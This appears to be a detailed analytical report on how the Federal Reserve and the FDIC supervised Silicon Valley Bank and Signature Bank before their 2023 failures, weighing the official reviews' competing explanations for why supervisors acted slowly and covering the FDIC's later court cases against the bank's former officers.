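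| | Deposits assumed to have a duration of 1 year | Deposits assumed to have a duration of 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Assets of $100, duration 4 years | Lose $4.00 | Lose $4.00 |
| Deposits of $90 | Bank's debt shrinks by $0.90 | Bank's debt shrinks by $2.70 |
| Equity of $10 | Loses $3.10 | Loses $1.30 |

The bank in the right-hand column reports less than half the risk, though it has the same assets and deposits. Silicon Valley Bank based its assumption that deposits would stay longer on a consultant's study and its own analysis, which the reviewers considered poor evidence. Much of the money had arrived recently, so the bank had little history to study, and customers tend to move deposits sooner when rates are rising fast. The change kept the risk measure within its limit only briefly.

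Meanwhile, managers were increasing the bank's actual risk. In March 2022 they began removing hedges, contracts that protected the bank against rising interest rates, because they worried that rates would soon fall and reduce income. They had removed them all by July. The Federal Reserve's policy rate rose from 0.25 percent in March to 4.5 percent in December.

Supervisors had some warning. The bank discussed the new deposit assumption with them in January 2022, and in April it showed them its own list of gaps in how it managed interest-rate risk. They recorded no concerns and did not change their plans. They had considered a full examination of interest-rate risk for 2022 but postponed it to the third quarter of 2023 to make room for work on governance and liquidity. The reviewers thought supervisors should have carried out a thorough, well-staffed review and issued Matters Requiring Immediate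 Attention (MRIAs).

In June 2022, a special internal report by other Federal Reserve staff listed the banks with the largest unrealized losses relative to their capital. According to the Federal Reserve, Silicon Valley Bank was on the list and was bigger than any bank ranked above it.

### Governance findings and the August downgrade

The team's next major examination, in the spring of 2022, covered governance. On May 31, examiners issued three MRIAs. They wrote that the board's oversight was inadequate, that the risk-management program was "not effective", and that internal auditors did not challenge managers enough. They had also found that executives' bonuses depended on profits and the share price, with little or no penalty for poor risk management. That year, one director told supervisors that controls always lag growth.

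The bank had 90 days to respond with a plan, and fixing its problems would take much longer. The Federal Reserve's reviewers thought supervisors could have recommended an enforcement action to contain the danger in the meantime. Such an action could have limited the risks the bank took, required more reporting to the board, or brought in an outside firm to check the bank's work. An enforcement action was probably the most useful measure the reviewers proposed, because it didn't depend on the bank fixing its problems first.

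The bank also had no chief risk officer from April to December 2022. Supervisors and bank executives had agreed that the previous one lacked the experience for a large bank. Federal rules required a bank of this size to have one, so supervisors could have cited a violation in another MRIA. After consulting Board staff, they decided against it because the bank was looking for a replacement.

On August 17, 2022, the bank received its first downgrade since at least 2017. Supervisors cut its management and composite ratings from 2 to 3 and rated the parent Deficient-1 for governance and controls. They lowered the liquidity rating only from 1 to 2, writing that the group's liquidity after stress still reflected "a sufficient buffer", although the group's own stress test was already showing that the buffer was insufficient.

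### A shortfall labeled "operational"

On July 1, 2022, the group became subject to Regulation YY, the Federal Reserve's stricter rules for large banks. One rule required it to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress. The group set the amount with its own model, which estimated how much cash customers and other claimants would take in a crisis. If that was more than the cash the group had or could raise quickly, it had a shortfall.

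The group had rebuilt its test in response to the November 2021 findings, and the new version showed a shortfall from the start. The 30-day shortfall reached about $18 billion at the end of August, and the 90-day shortfall reached about $23 billion at the end of September.

Managers and supervisors agreed to call the 30-day shortfall "operational" and the 90-day one "real". The group owned plenty of securities, but it had not arranged to borrow against enough of them at short notice, so they didn't all count toward the 30-day test. On this view, the group needed better borrowing arrangements more than it needed money. The distinction makes some sense in principle, but without those arrangements a bank might not be able to borrow in time to pay its depositors. Managers planned to fix the problem by the end of 2022 but had not finished by March 2023.

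In October 2022 the group lowered its assumptions about how much cash it would need, by about $8 billion for undrawn loans and about $5 billion for payments during the day. These changes equaled more than two-thirds of August's 30-day shortfall but added no cash. The group was also taking real steps to increase its liquidity, such as borrowing more from a Federal Home Loan Bank. The reviewers could not establish why managers changed the assumptions, but they thought the timing should have worried supervisors.

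Supervisors knew about the new assumptions and planned to check them in early 2023, during a review of liquidity at several large banks. That review had reached only preliminary conclusions when the bank failed. The reviewers thought SVB had too little evidence for another assumption, that many depositors would wait until after day 30 to withdraw. In the worst case they considered, moving those withdrawals into the first 30 days would add $27 billion to outflows in that period.

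The Federal Reserve's summary of its review called the shortfall a violation of Regulation YY, but a more detailed chapter called it only an apparent violation. The reviewers thought supervisors should have issued an MRIA ordering the group to raise more liquidity immediately, and should have lowered its liquidity ratings. The case for action was stronger here than in most other instances because supervisors would have been enforcing a specific rule, using a number from the group's own model.

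### The memorandum that never went out

A Deficient-1 rating creates a presumption that supervisors will take informal enforcement action. Soon after the August letter, San Francisco and California's banking agency planned a memorandum of understanding. Three Federal Reserve offices and the state agency worked on the draft, and they also considered whether to wait for the results of upcoming examinations. When the bank failed, almost seven months after the letter, the draft was about to go back to the state agency for another round of comments. (The reviewers put the drafting time at more than seven months.)

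The draft memorandum might not have helped much. By the Federal Reserve's description, it covered the board and senior managers, risk management, information technology, liquidity, outside suppliers and internal audit, but not interest-rate risk. No court could have enforced it, and by the autumn of 2022 the bank already owned the securities that were losing value. Issuing the memorandum promptly might still have pushed the bank to arrange emergency borrowing sooner.

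### Warnings from November 2022 to February 2023

Supervisors began to act on the bank's interest-rate risk in November. At an internal ratings meeting on October 11, they had left its rating for sensitivity to market risk at 2. The bank's managers then told them that net interest income would fall in the fourth quarter, although the bank's model had predicted that higher rates would raise it. On November 1 supervisors decided to downgrade the rating to 3, and on November 15 they issued a Matter Requiring Attention (MRA) because they considered the bank's interest-rate simulations unreliable. They had still not sent the bank its new rating when it closed four months later.

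On December 1 the San Francisco team sent senior officials a memo on how the bank would cope with a recession. Clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion during the year, or 12.5 percent of the money they kept with or through the bank. The team identified liquidity as the greatest exposure and warned that the bank could suffer large losses if withdrawals forced it to sell securities, which is close to what happened in March. The memo did not lead to an order or a new liquidity rating. The reviewers thought that by early 2023 supervisors should have considered lowering the parent's governance rating to "Deficient-2", the worst grade, which applies when weaknesses threaten a firm's safety.

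According to the Federal Reserve, the group had 31 open findings by the end of 2022, about three times as many as similar firms had. However, the Federal Reserve's list of the 31 runs to March 2023 and includes one from January 2023. Twelve of the findings were matters requiring immediate attention (MRIAs). Thirteen of the 31 concerned technology and data security, and only one concerned interest rates. All six liquidity findings from November 2021 were still open. The total shows that examiners thought the group was badly run, but it is a poor guide to how well they understood the risk that destroyed the group.

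On February 14, 2023, Federal Reserve staff briefed the Board of Governors on how rising interest rates were affecting banks. They concluded that banks with large unrealized losses "face significant safety and soundness risks" and used Silicon Valley Bank, which failed 24 days later, as an example. The next steps they listed included training for examiners, an information session for bankers and articles to raise awareness. The Federal Reserve's reviewers noted that the briefing was meant to inform the governors and did not focus on the danger to Silicon Valley Bank's safety.

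### March 8 to 10, 2023

On the afternoon of Wednesday, March 8, the group announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion of new capital. The securities it sold were not classified as held-to-maturity, so it did not have to revalue the ones that were. But depositors learned from the announcement that the bank needed money. Another California bank, Silvergate, said the same day that it was closing down.

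Venture investors and the companies they backed spread the alarm through social media and their own networks. On Thursday customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits. The bank expected them to take another $100 billion on Friday. By comparison, customers withdrew $19 billion over 16 days in the run on Washington Mutual, according to estimates the Federal Reserve cites.

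The bank tried to borrow against its securities, but it had placed little collateral with the Federal Reserve's discount window, which lends to banks, and had not made a test transaction there in 2022. It could not move securities quickly enough from its custodian or from the Federal Home Loan Bank. In November 2021, examiners had criticized the bank for not testing these sources of funding. The reviewers thought better preparation would probably not have saved the bank from a run of this size, but might have made the failure more orderly.

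California's banking agency closed the bank on Friday morning. That day, several executives and other staff received cash bonuses for their work in 2022. The FDIC first estimated the loss to its insurance fund at $20 billion and lowered the figure to about $16.1 billion in May.

### Satisfactory ratings as a defense

The FDIC blocked about $2 billion that the parent company had on deposit at the bank, and the parent sued to recover it. A trust took over the case after the parent's bankruptcy plan took effect in November 2024. The two sides later agreed that the claim was worth $1.71 billion unless the FDIC could show that the parent owed the bank more. The FDIC argued that the parent did owe more, because its officers had mismanaged the bank's investments. Judge Beth Labson Freeman heard the case without a jury in San Jose in the summer of 2026.

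Daniel Beck, the former chief financial officer, testified that the bank had consistently received satisfactory ratings from regulators, had acted to reduce its risks and had taken expert advice, according to Law360's *Ex-SVB Exec Defends Bank's Risk Appetite In FDIC Trial*.

How well the ratings support this defense depends on when the bank made each decision. The FDIC's expert traced the largest loss, at least $4.52 billion, to $32.7 billion of long-term securities that the bank bought in the first nine months of 2021, while it was breaking its own risk limit. Its ratings were all 1s and 2s at the time, which supports Beck's defense of the most expensive decision. The defense is weaker for the hedges, since examiners issued three MRIAs on governance before the bank removed its last hedges. It fails for the $294 million dividend that the bank paid its parent in December 2022, four months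 after the downgrade to 3. Gregory Becker, the former chief executive, acknowledged at the trial that he sold nearly $30 million of stock while regulators were downgrading the bank's risk management, according to Law360's *SVB's CEO Was Paid Millions As Risk Rating Slid, Judge Told*.

Freeman ruled for the FDIC on August 28, 2026, and the trust got nothing. Stempel (2026), in *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse*, reported that she found Beck, the treasurer and others negligent for taking excessive risks, with the board's encouragement. According to Legge, she found that the officers knew their purchases would worsen the breach of the bank's limit. She also rejected the defense that they had relied on expert advice, because they had repeatedly acted against it. A satisfactory rating would also have been a weak excuse, because it did not change the limit that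 the officers knew they were breaking.

The trust blamed the losses on the run and on the FDIC's later sale of the securities. Freeman found that the losses came before the failure and that the bank would have had to sell securities even without a run. But the FDIC chose not to argue that the officers' misconduct caused the bank to fail, so the ruling settles what their decisions cost but not whether the bank could have survived.

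The FDIC is also suing 17 former executives and directors, including Becker and Beck, for gross negligence and breach of duty. It filed the case in January 2025, and lawyers for a former chief risk officer called her inclusion "outrageous," Claims Journal's *FDIC Sues 17 Former Silicon Valley Bank Executives, Directors Over Collapse* (2025) reported. Another judge let the case proceed that October, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank’s Failure* (2025), and it was still pending when Freeman ruled. The FDIC may find it harder to win against the 11 defendants who were only directors. Freeman had applied an ordinary negligence standard to the officers, but California law gives directors more protection, Bloomberg Tax's *Ex-SVB Officers Lose FDIC Fight to Use Stronger Liability Shield* (2026) explained.

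## Why the Federal Reserve was slow: the competing explanations

Official reviews agree that the Federal Reserve acted too late at Silicon Valley Bank but disagree about why. Some attribute the delay to policies from 2018 and 2019 that aimed to lighten supervision, and others to much older habits of caution. Reversing the policies should make supervisors faster if the policies caused the delay, but if the habits did, supervisors could be just as slow under leaders who want them to be tough.

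### Who investigated, and what they had at stake

Staff who had not supervised the bank conducted Michael Barr's review between March 13 and April 28, 2023, by reading internal records and interviewing colleagues. The Federal Reserve warned that longer work might lead to different conclusions. It also published many normally confidential supervisory documents, so outsiders could check the review against them. Barr had been in charge of supervision since July 2022, so he had an interest in finding fault with earlier policies. Michelle Bowman, another member of the Board of Governors, complained in June 2023 that the report "was the product of one board member" and that the others had not reviewed it before publication, according to Central Banking's *Fed's Bowman questions Barr's bank failures report*.

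The Federal Reserve's inspector general had more time and more independence than Barr. The law requires an investigation when a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, and the Federal Reserve OIG published its findings in September 2023. American Banker's *Bowman doubles down on call for outside review of SVB failure* described them as largely mirroring Barr's. Davis Polk, a law firm that advises banks, stressed the differences, above all that the inspector general did not blame a less assertive culture. Bowman said a week later that the Federal Reserve's reviews "have not reached entirely consistent conclusions", as ABA Banking Journal's *Fed's Bowman seeks third-party review of bank failure response* (2023) reported. The two reviews give much the same account of what happened and differ mainly on how far the attitude of the Federal Reserve's leaders was to blame.

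Bowman became vice chair for supervision in 2025 and hired a consulting firm, Starling, to investigate the failures again. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the 2023 review as rushed and limited in scope, and argues that people can judge the events more objectively with time. But Bowman had a stake too, because she had voted as a governor for the 2019 rules that Barr's review criticized.

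### Lighter rules for large banks

Those rules, and the 2018 law behind them, are known as tailoring. The law raised the asset threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion for the automatic application of strict federal standards, and let the Federal Reserve decide which standards to apply to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. Barr's review concluded that the changes lowered standards, made the system more complex and promoted "a less assertive supervisory approach", as Banking Exchange's *Fed Lists Supervisory Failings in SVB Collapse* reported.

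The lower standards affected Silicon Valley Bank partly through timing. The bank had about $50 billion in assets at the start of 2018, so under the old threshold it would probably have entered the large-bank program about three years sooner, before its deposits surged. Instead, the Federal Reserve's reviewers noted, it had "a long runway" to meet higher standards while it grew rapidly.

The second was liquidity. Under the older rules, the group would have had to meet the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of estimated withdrawals. Barr's reviewers estimated that it would have been 9 percent short in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. A breach of this published ratio would have been harder to explain away than the shortfall shown by the bank's own model, a shortfall that managers and supervisors had agreed to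 call "operational".

*A Mea Culpa From the Fed*, published by the American Action Forum, a think tank that favors lighter regulation, argues that the deregulation was largely unrelated to Silicon Valley Bank's collapse and that the old rules would not have prevented it. The second claim is strong. Customers withdrew or were about to withdraw $142 billion in two days, about 86 percent of all deposits, and closing a 17 percent gap in liquid assets would not have covered that. The old capital rules also ignored losses on securities that a bank planned to hold to maturity, and most of Silicon Valley Bank's losses were on those securities. But the old rules might still have made the bank safer in the years before the run.

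Tailoring does much less to explain why supervisors hesitated after they had found problems. Nothing in the 2018 law or the 2019 rules stopped them from cutting the bank's liquidity rating in November 2021 or issuing an order in 2022. Starling's initial findings contradict only the claim that the tailoring mandate delayed supervisory action. They can be right even if tailoring left the bank with weaker rules and a smaller team of examiners.

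### A higher burden of proof

Barr's review also blamed a change in attitude. Staff repeatedly told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks, meet a higher standard of proof before reaching a conclusion, and show that they had given banks due process. No formal policy required this, but staff said they had picked it up from internal discussions and from watching how others behaved.

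That makes the claim hard to test. The banking-law blogger bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called it one of the review's most interesting and most nebulous conclusions. The evidence is mostly what staff remembered after a public failure, when they had reason to blame a former boss, Randal Quarles, who was vice chair for supervision until October 2021. But many people described the same pressure, and a shift that leaders never wrote down would leave little other evidence.

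A higher burden of proof could explain why supervisors delayed giving Silicon Valley Bank's parent company a poor governance rating in the autumn of 2021, but so could ordinary caution about reversing another team's recent rating.

The best evidence against a recent change comes from Barr's review itself. The Federal Reserve's reviewers looked back at three studies from the years after the 2008 crisis:

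- In 2009, outside reviewers working for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York criticized supervisors for "excessive risk aversion and deference", especially when banks were profitable. They also described delays from "a consensus-driven culture" and a shift toward reviewing banks' risk processes instead of the risks themselves.
- In 2010, an internal Federal Reserve study found that supervisors who identified weaknesses did not always demand swift correction or hold managers accountable.
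- In 2011, the inspector general studied 35 failures of state-chartered banks that the Federal Reserve supervised. Many examiners had identified the main risks but had not taken strong enough action in time. They often concluded that action was necessary only when it was too late to help the bank.

Seven to nine years before tailoring, these studies described nearly every fault that investigators later found at Silicon Valley Bank. The comparison has limits. The 2009 and 2010 studies concentrated on the largest banks, and the Federal Reserve never formally completed either, while the 35 failed banks were small and failed mainly because of bad loans. Still, a 2018 policy can't have created habits that reviewers described in 2009, though it could have made them worse.

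Barr's reviewers also saw causes beyond the new attitude. They wrote that supervisors focused on building consensus and felt a need for "ironclad" assessments of what had already gone wrong, when they should have been judging what could go wrong. Individual examiners often identified the central problems, but supervisors "failed to take collective action". The reviewers added that this hesitancy is hardest to overcome when the economy and the bank are doing well, which echoes the 2009 study.

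### A bank that outgrew its examiners

The inspector general's first two findings, which are more concrete, are that the regional-bank team did not change its approach as Silicon Valley Bank grew larger and more complex, and that the Federal Reserve mishandled the bank's move to the large-bank team.

The Federal Reserve OIG gives four reasons why the regional team did not adapt: it had too few examiners and hours, it lacked experience with large and complex banks, the pandemic interrupted examinations, and the framework was revised after the 2018 law and 2019 rules. The inspector general therefore also puts some of the blame on tailoring. The report recommended checking whether the statistical models used to plan examinations suit banks that grow fast or depend on one industry. Both supervisors and managers seemed to assume that loyalty would keep depositors at the bank.

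The handover to the large-bank program came late. According to Banking Exchange's *Federal Reserve Should Have Scrutinized SVB's Interest Rate Risk*, Silicon Valley Bank had more than $100 billion in assets by December 2020, was forecasting further growth and planned to buy a wealth-management business. Yet the program waited to staff a dedicated team until June 2021, when the bank formally crossed the threshold, which is based on average assets over four quarters. The two teams also worked together poorly. The inspector general blamed a lack of guidance from the Board and concerns about supervising the bank under the stricter large-bank standards. If officials held back because those standards did not apply yet, tailoring contributed to the poor handover by raising the threshold. The old threshold would also have required a handover, but when the bank was a quarter of the size it later reached.

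This explanation works well up to the summer of 2021. There were too few examiners for the job, and the inspector general's evidence for this includes staffing and hours as well as recollections. The explanation works less well afterward, because the new team had the skill to identify most of the important liquidity weaknesses within four months of taking over, yet took nine more months to lower the liquidity rating by one grade.

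### Process instead of risk

Bowman and the bank-regulation lawyer Jeremy Newell both argue that supervisors paid too much attention to how banks manage risk and too little to the risks themselves. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), Newell described examiners working through thousands of pages of procedures while handling competing internal priorities. He wanted clear rules, expert examiners with an independent view, and a disciplined focus on risks that could make a bank fail.

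Bowman said the Federal Reserve took its "eye off the ball" and was "distracted" by matters not directly linked to financial danger, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. In a July 2026 speech posted on the Federal Reserve's website, she concluded that "more findings do not equal better supervision".

In another speech that November, she said supervisors had issued 54 matters requiring attention before the bank failed, according to EconoTimes' *BIS publishes speech on failures in Silicon Valley Bank oversight* (2026). The bank had 31 findings open near the end, so the 54 presumably include those it had closed. Many of the matters concerned processes, such as how the bank measured interest-rate risk. Between 2019 and March 2023, none required it to buy shorter-term securities or to restructure the ones it intended to hold to maturity.

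Barr's review supports this criticism. It called the supervisory program too focused on oversight requirements and found that supervisors treated some serious risks as "a process to fix" when those risks already threatened the bank's survival. The inspector general likewise described large-bank supervisors as inclined to concentrate on risk management and its processes. Its third finding is that they should have looked closely at how rising rates were affecting the bank's securities. It also recommended reminding examination teams to read the reports in which other Federal Reserve staff warn them of such risks. One such special report had listed Silicon Valley Bank in June 2022.

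The argument is convincing for interest-rate risk, because the bank kept breaching its own limit and examiners responded with advice it was free to ignore. It is weaker for liquidity, where the process findings did expose the problem. In November 2021 examiners told the bank to fix its stress test, and the corrected test showed a shortfall of many billions of dollars. Supervisors then had a clear measure of financial risk and still did not act on it. When they had looked only at the bank's financial condition, they had given its liquidity the highest rating because it owned so many government-backed securities.

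The missing order about securities also looks less useful given the bank's balance sheet. By the end of 2022, the unrealized loss on its held-to-maturity securities nearly equaled its equity, so an order to restructure them would have turned most of that equity into a reported loss. The order would have done the most good in 2021, while interest rates were low and the bank was still buying. But supervisors were giving it satisfactory ratings then, and the danger was only a forecast. An examiner would have had to challenge a profitable bank without any losses as evidence, and examiners were reluctant to do that according to both the burden-of-proof and older-habit explanations.

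### When doing nothing feels safer

Bowman (2026) presented Starling's first results on September 18 in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reported that Starling found a "long-standing culture of risk aversion". Examiners believed that doing nothing was safer for them personally than risking a mistake by acting, and it was unclear who had the authority to decide. Bowman said staff "knew, or should have known" about SVB's vulnerabilities as early as March 2022.

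A simple model shows how those two pressures could work. Suppose an examiner expects a personal penalty of 1 for restricting a bank that turns out to be sound, and a penalty of 4 for leaving alone a bank that fails. If the chance of failure without action is *p*, the average penalty is (1 − *p*) × 1 for acting and *p* × 4 for waiting. Acting is safer for the examiner only when *p* is above one in five.

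Now suppose that leaders demand more proof, which doubles the penalty for a mistaken action. The examiner then waits until *p* is above one in three. If leaders instead keep the old standard of proof but several offices share the decision, each person's blame for a failure falls from 4 to 2, and the threshold also rises to one in three. Barr's higher burden of proof and Starling's unclear authority would therefore lead examiners to behave the same way.

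The phrase "knew, or should have known" covers two different faults. Supervisors who knew about a danger and waited need a reason to act sooner, while supervisors who missed it need better analysis. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners knew the bank had prepared badly for large withdrawals, and had written this down by March 2022. "Should have known" fits interest rate risk better, because the bank had shown examiners the warning signs and they still rated its sensitivity to market risk satisfactory in August 2022. By March 2022, the bank had already bought the securities that caused its largest losses, but supervisors could still have objected when it removed its hedges, and could have pushed it to raise capital or arrange emergency borrowing.

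In its second report, which followed on November 30, Starling found that supervisors had taken substantial action without fixing the bank's vulnerabilities. It attributed the failure to the division of responsibility and authority between the Board and the Reserve Banks. According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026), Starling found that three of the four people who had held the vice chair's post or done its work described its authority as executive, meaning that the vice chair directs supervision. The fourth described it as federated, or shared across the system. Examiners in San Francisco were therefore probably unsure who could decide.

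The first report describes supervisors who avoided acting and the second describes busy ones, but the bank's record suggests how both could be true. An examiner risks little criticism by asking a bank to improve a stress test, even if the bank turns out to be healthy, but risks more by restricting its growth or dividends. Examiners who wanted to avoid blame could therefore issue many findings and still put off the measures that would have changed what the bank did.

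Divided authority explains why the draft memorandum of understanding was still passing among three Federal Reserve offices and a state agency when the bank failed. On its own, it is a weaker explanation for why supervisors were so slow at this bank, because the Board and the Reserve Banks have shared supervision for decades, including at banks where supervisors acted in time.

Starling also disputed the common account that social media caused the run. Charles River Associates, a consulting firm Starling hired, found that 96 percent of the related social media activity came after the failure was already inevitable. That figure may not capture private messages among investors. If the figure is right, though, supervisors have less reason to say that social media caused a run they could not have foreseen.

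### Objections to the Starling review

Senate Democrats objected to the review before it had produced anything. In a June 2026 letter to Bowman, they wrote that Starling appeared to be "deeply connected" to Quarles, who designed the 2019 rules (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). American Banker reported that Quarles had worked for the firm. Starling was judging whether Quarles's policies had contributed to a bank failure, and it later concluded that they had not delayed supervisors.

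A second letter, sent to the Federal Reserve's inspector general in July, raised concerns about the cost. It argued that another review might be wasteful because at least three government reviews had already covered the failure (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). It also cited reports that Starling had asked for two extensions and was trying to renegotiate its contract on better terms. After the September speech, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Bowman of hiring "partisan friends" and called the findings an attempt to rewrite history to justify more deregulation.

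Bowman replied that the review was "not about assigning blame" but meant to draw lessons from the past. Starling promised an inquiry based on facts, not politics. Neither reply addressed Starling's ties to Quarles. The Federal Reserve did not release the full report with the speech, though publishing the evidence would have been a better answer. Starling's co-founder, Erich Hoefer, said the firm could not share the report without the client's permission.

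The more serious problem with the September findings is that they came from assessing the conclusions of three earlier government reviews, as *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) reported. Starling rejected tailoring as a cause of delay, although one of those reviews, Barr's, had reached the opposite conclusion. Reassessing the reviews can find errors in them, but it adds no new testimony about whether staff felt pressure from above.

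Bowman's defense of Quarles is also incomplete. She pointed out that he had stepped down in October 2021, before the bank's vulnerabilities became most apparent. But staff who have learned to expect demands for more proof still expect them after the official who wanted it leaves. The first urgent liquidity findings came only weeks after he left, and the decision to delay the parent's ratings came that same autumn.

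Starling interviewed current and former Federal Reserve officials for its second report, which answers part of the criticism. The report found persistent, recurring problems that were not limited to particular officials or policy positions, according to CFi.CN's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. That finding would count against Barr's explanation, but American Banker reported that some former Federal Reserve staff had declined to take part, including people who could compare supervision before and after 2018. Starling plans four reports, with the last due in early 2027.

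### Which explanations conflict

| Explanation | Federal Reserve review under Barr | Federal Reserve OIG | Starling and Bowman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailoring | A cause | One reason the regional team did not adapt | Did not cause the delays |
| Pressure from leaders for more proof | A cause | Not among its findings | Problems not tied to particular officials or policies |
| Consensus and unclear authority | A cause | Poor guidance and cooperation during the handover | The main cause |
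| Process ahead of risk | A cause | A tendency of large-bank supervisors | A cause |

The accounts agree most about attention to process. They also agree that the Federal Reserve's internal arrangements slowed decisions, although they describe different parts of the problem. The inspector general's account best covers the years to mid-2021, and Starling's best covers 2022, so both could be correct. The accounts conflict mainly over whether leaders between 2018 and 2021 made supervisors more timid than before.

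The bank's last months partly test these explanations, because Barr, who favored tougher supervision, took over in July 2022. If pressure from the previous leaders had been the main obstacle, supervisors should have started escalating problems faster. They downgraded the bank in August, but the governance findings behind that decision dated from May. They then spent almost seven months on a memorandum that they never issued. This favors the explanation that supervisors were slow out of older habit, although eight months is a short time for a new leader to change how thousands of people work.

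A better test would measure, across many banks, how long supervisors took to move from a serious finding to a downgrade or enforcement action before and after 2018. If pressure from leaders mattered most, the delay should have grown after 2018 even at banks whose rules stayed the same. If tailoring was responsible, the delay should have grown mainly at banks that the new thresholds moved into a lighter category. If the cause was an old habit, the delay should have been about as long before 2018 as after. The test would also need to account for the economy, because supervisors find it harder to act when banks are making money, and most banks did well in those years.

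The OCC would be a useful comparison because it applied the same 2018 law without Quarles or a division between a Board and Reserve Banks. GAO estimated that 12 percent of the OCC's findings stayed open for more than four years, which suggests that slow correction is not unique to the Federal Reserve, but the estimate doesn't show whether the OCC became slower after 2018.

Internal notes from vetting meetings before and after 2018 might show motives more directly. They might record whether officials began rejecting proposed findings that they would once have approved, and what reasons they gave. Barr's explanation would gain support if officials cited the burden on the bank or the wishes of the Board, and Starling's would if they worried about being overruled or didn't know whose approval was needed. The documents that the Federal Reserve released in 2023 concern Silicon Valley Bank, so they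 can't show how the same officials treated similar banks before the policy changed.

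## Signature, First Republic and Credit Suisse: three contrasts from 2023

Three other large banks collapsed within eight weeks of Silicon Valley Bank, and the Federal Reserve was not the lead supervisor of any of them. The FDIC supervised Signature Bank in New York and First Republic Bank in San Francisco, and FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, oversaw Credit Suisse. The run on Silicon Valley Bank unsettled depositors at all three, but their supervisors had made different mistakes.

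### Signature Bank: four years of the same findings

Signature lent mainly to property owners and businesses. Its assets grew from $43.1 billion at the end of 2017 to $118.4 billion at the end of 2021, when 92 percent of its deposits were uninsured. About 60 customers held 40 percent of the deposits, and cryptocurrency businesses held 27 percent.

The bank failed on March 12, 2023. The FDIC (2023) published a review of its own work on April 28, written by staff from outside its supervision division. The table combines the ratings, the findings still open and the delays that the reviewers recorded:

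| Year examined | Open liquidity findings | Liquidity rating | Management rating | Composite rating | Days from year-end to annual report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 212 |
| 2018 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 212 |
| 2019 | 18 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 276 |
| 2020 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 323 |
| 2021 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 347 |

In the 2019 cycle, examiners found that Signature lacked an adequate plan for raising cash in an emergency, and that its stress test was poor and its internal controls were weak. They made the emergency plan a matter requiring board attention, the FDIC's more serious grade of finding. They repeated the criticisms in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and the finding on the emergency plan was still open when the bank failed.

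Signature's managers were "generally dismissive" of findings, according to FDIC staff, and often changed just enough to satisfy the examiners. In 2021, crypto deposits passed the bank's own warning level of 10 percent of assets, so managers raised the level to 35 percent. Examiners gave them a paper on the role of uninsured deposits in the failures of Washington Mutual and IndyMac. The managers replied that Signature was different because it had close relationships with its customers. The bank's president was still rejecting the examiners' concerns at noon on March 10, 2023, a few hours before the run reached Signature.

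The reviewers thought the FDIC should have lowered Signature's management rating from 2 to 3 by the second half of 2021. That would probably have lowered the composite rating to 3 as well and made enforcement possible. Instead, the FDIC left both at 2 until the day before the bank closed. It had taken informal action over money-laundering controls in 2016 but none over liquidity. As at Washington Mutual, supervisors found it easier to act on money laundering than on the bank's most serious weakness.

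Signature's cash partly explains the examiners' restraint. The bank held $29.8 billion in cash at the end of 2021, which made a liquidity rating worse than 3 hard to defend, although that fell to $6.1 billion over the next year. But the cash did not justify rating management as satisfactory when it had left the same problems unfixed since 2019.

### Late letters and empty posts

The FDIC's letters to Signature were often very late. Seventeen of 36 letters on individual examinations went out at least 250 days after the work began. The delay with the worst consequences followed an examination of the bank's governance in the spring of 2022. Examiners described their findings to managers and several directors that May, but the FDIC's New York office held back the letter because it had not finished the annual report for 2021. It sent that report in December, calling oversight by the board and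 managers satisfactory. About 40 days later, it sent the governance letter, which said that governance needed improvement.

FDIC officials pointed out that Signature had known the findings since May and could have started work on them. But two directors complained that the letter was much harsher than the account managers had given them. Until a letter arrives, a board may hear about the problems mainly from the people the examiners are criticizing. Signature's reply to the most serious governance findings was due on March 9, 2023. Its managers asked for more time, and the bank failed on March 12.

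Understaffing at the FDIC was part of the problem. The agency authorized three full-time examiners for Signature in 2017, five from 2018 and seven in 2022, but the team had at least one vacancy 60 percent of the time. The FDIC twice advertised for a team leader and found no qualified applicant. Across the New York region, about 40 percent of large-bank examiner posts were empty or filled by temporary staff. Officials blamed the cost of living, better pay elsewhere and easier jobs at the same grade within the FDIC.

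These staff shortages explain the late letters well. They also explain some missed problems, because experienced examiners found weaknesses in the governance examination that officials thought had probably existed for years. The shortages explain the ratings less well, because the FDIC, with borrowed staff, came close to or exceeded its planned examination hours in every year except 2018, and the understaffed team had already documented the liquidity problem.

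From 2017 to mid-2022, the FDIC also privately gave Signature a C for the risk it posed to the deposit insurance fund, meaning heightened risk under stress, while officially giving the bank a satisfactory composite rating. It had done the same at Washington Mutual in 2007, but there the OTS had kept it away from the loan files. At Signature, the FDIC was the main federal supervisor and had all the access it wanted. It also doesn't share power with regional Reserve Banks, so the Federal Reserve's unusual structure can't be the whole reason that supervisors were slow before the failures of 2023.

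The run on Signature exposed the weaknesses that examiners had been describing. On March 10, customers asked to withdraw 20 percent of the bank's deposits. Managers struggled to calculate how much they needed to borrow, approached the Federal Home Loan Bank too late in the day, and had too little collateral at the Federal Reserve. They kept counting on loans to private equity funds, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had refused to accept as collateral. By Sunday, customers were waiting to withdraw $7.9 billion, and the bank could raise at most $3 billion. The gap was small for a bank with $110 billion in assets. If the bank had been better prepared to borrow, it might have survived Monday, though more withdrawals would probably have followed.

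The agency's inspector general, FDIC OIG (2023), likewise found that the FDIC had missed opportunities to downgrade management and escalate its concerns.

### First Republic: strengths that depended on low rates

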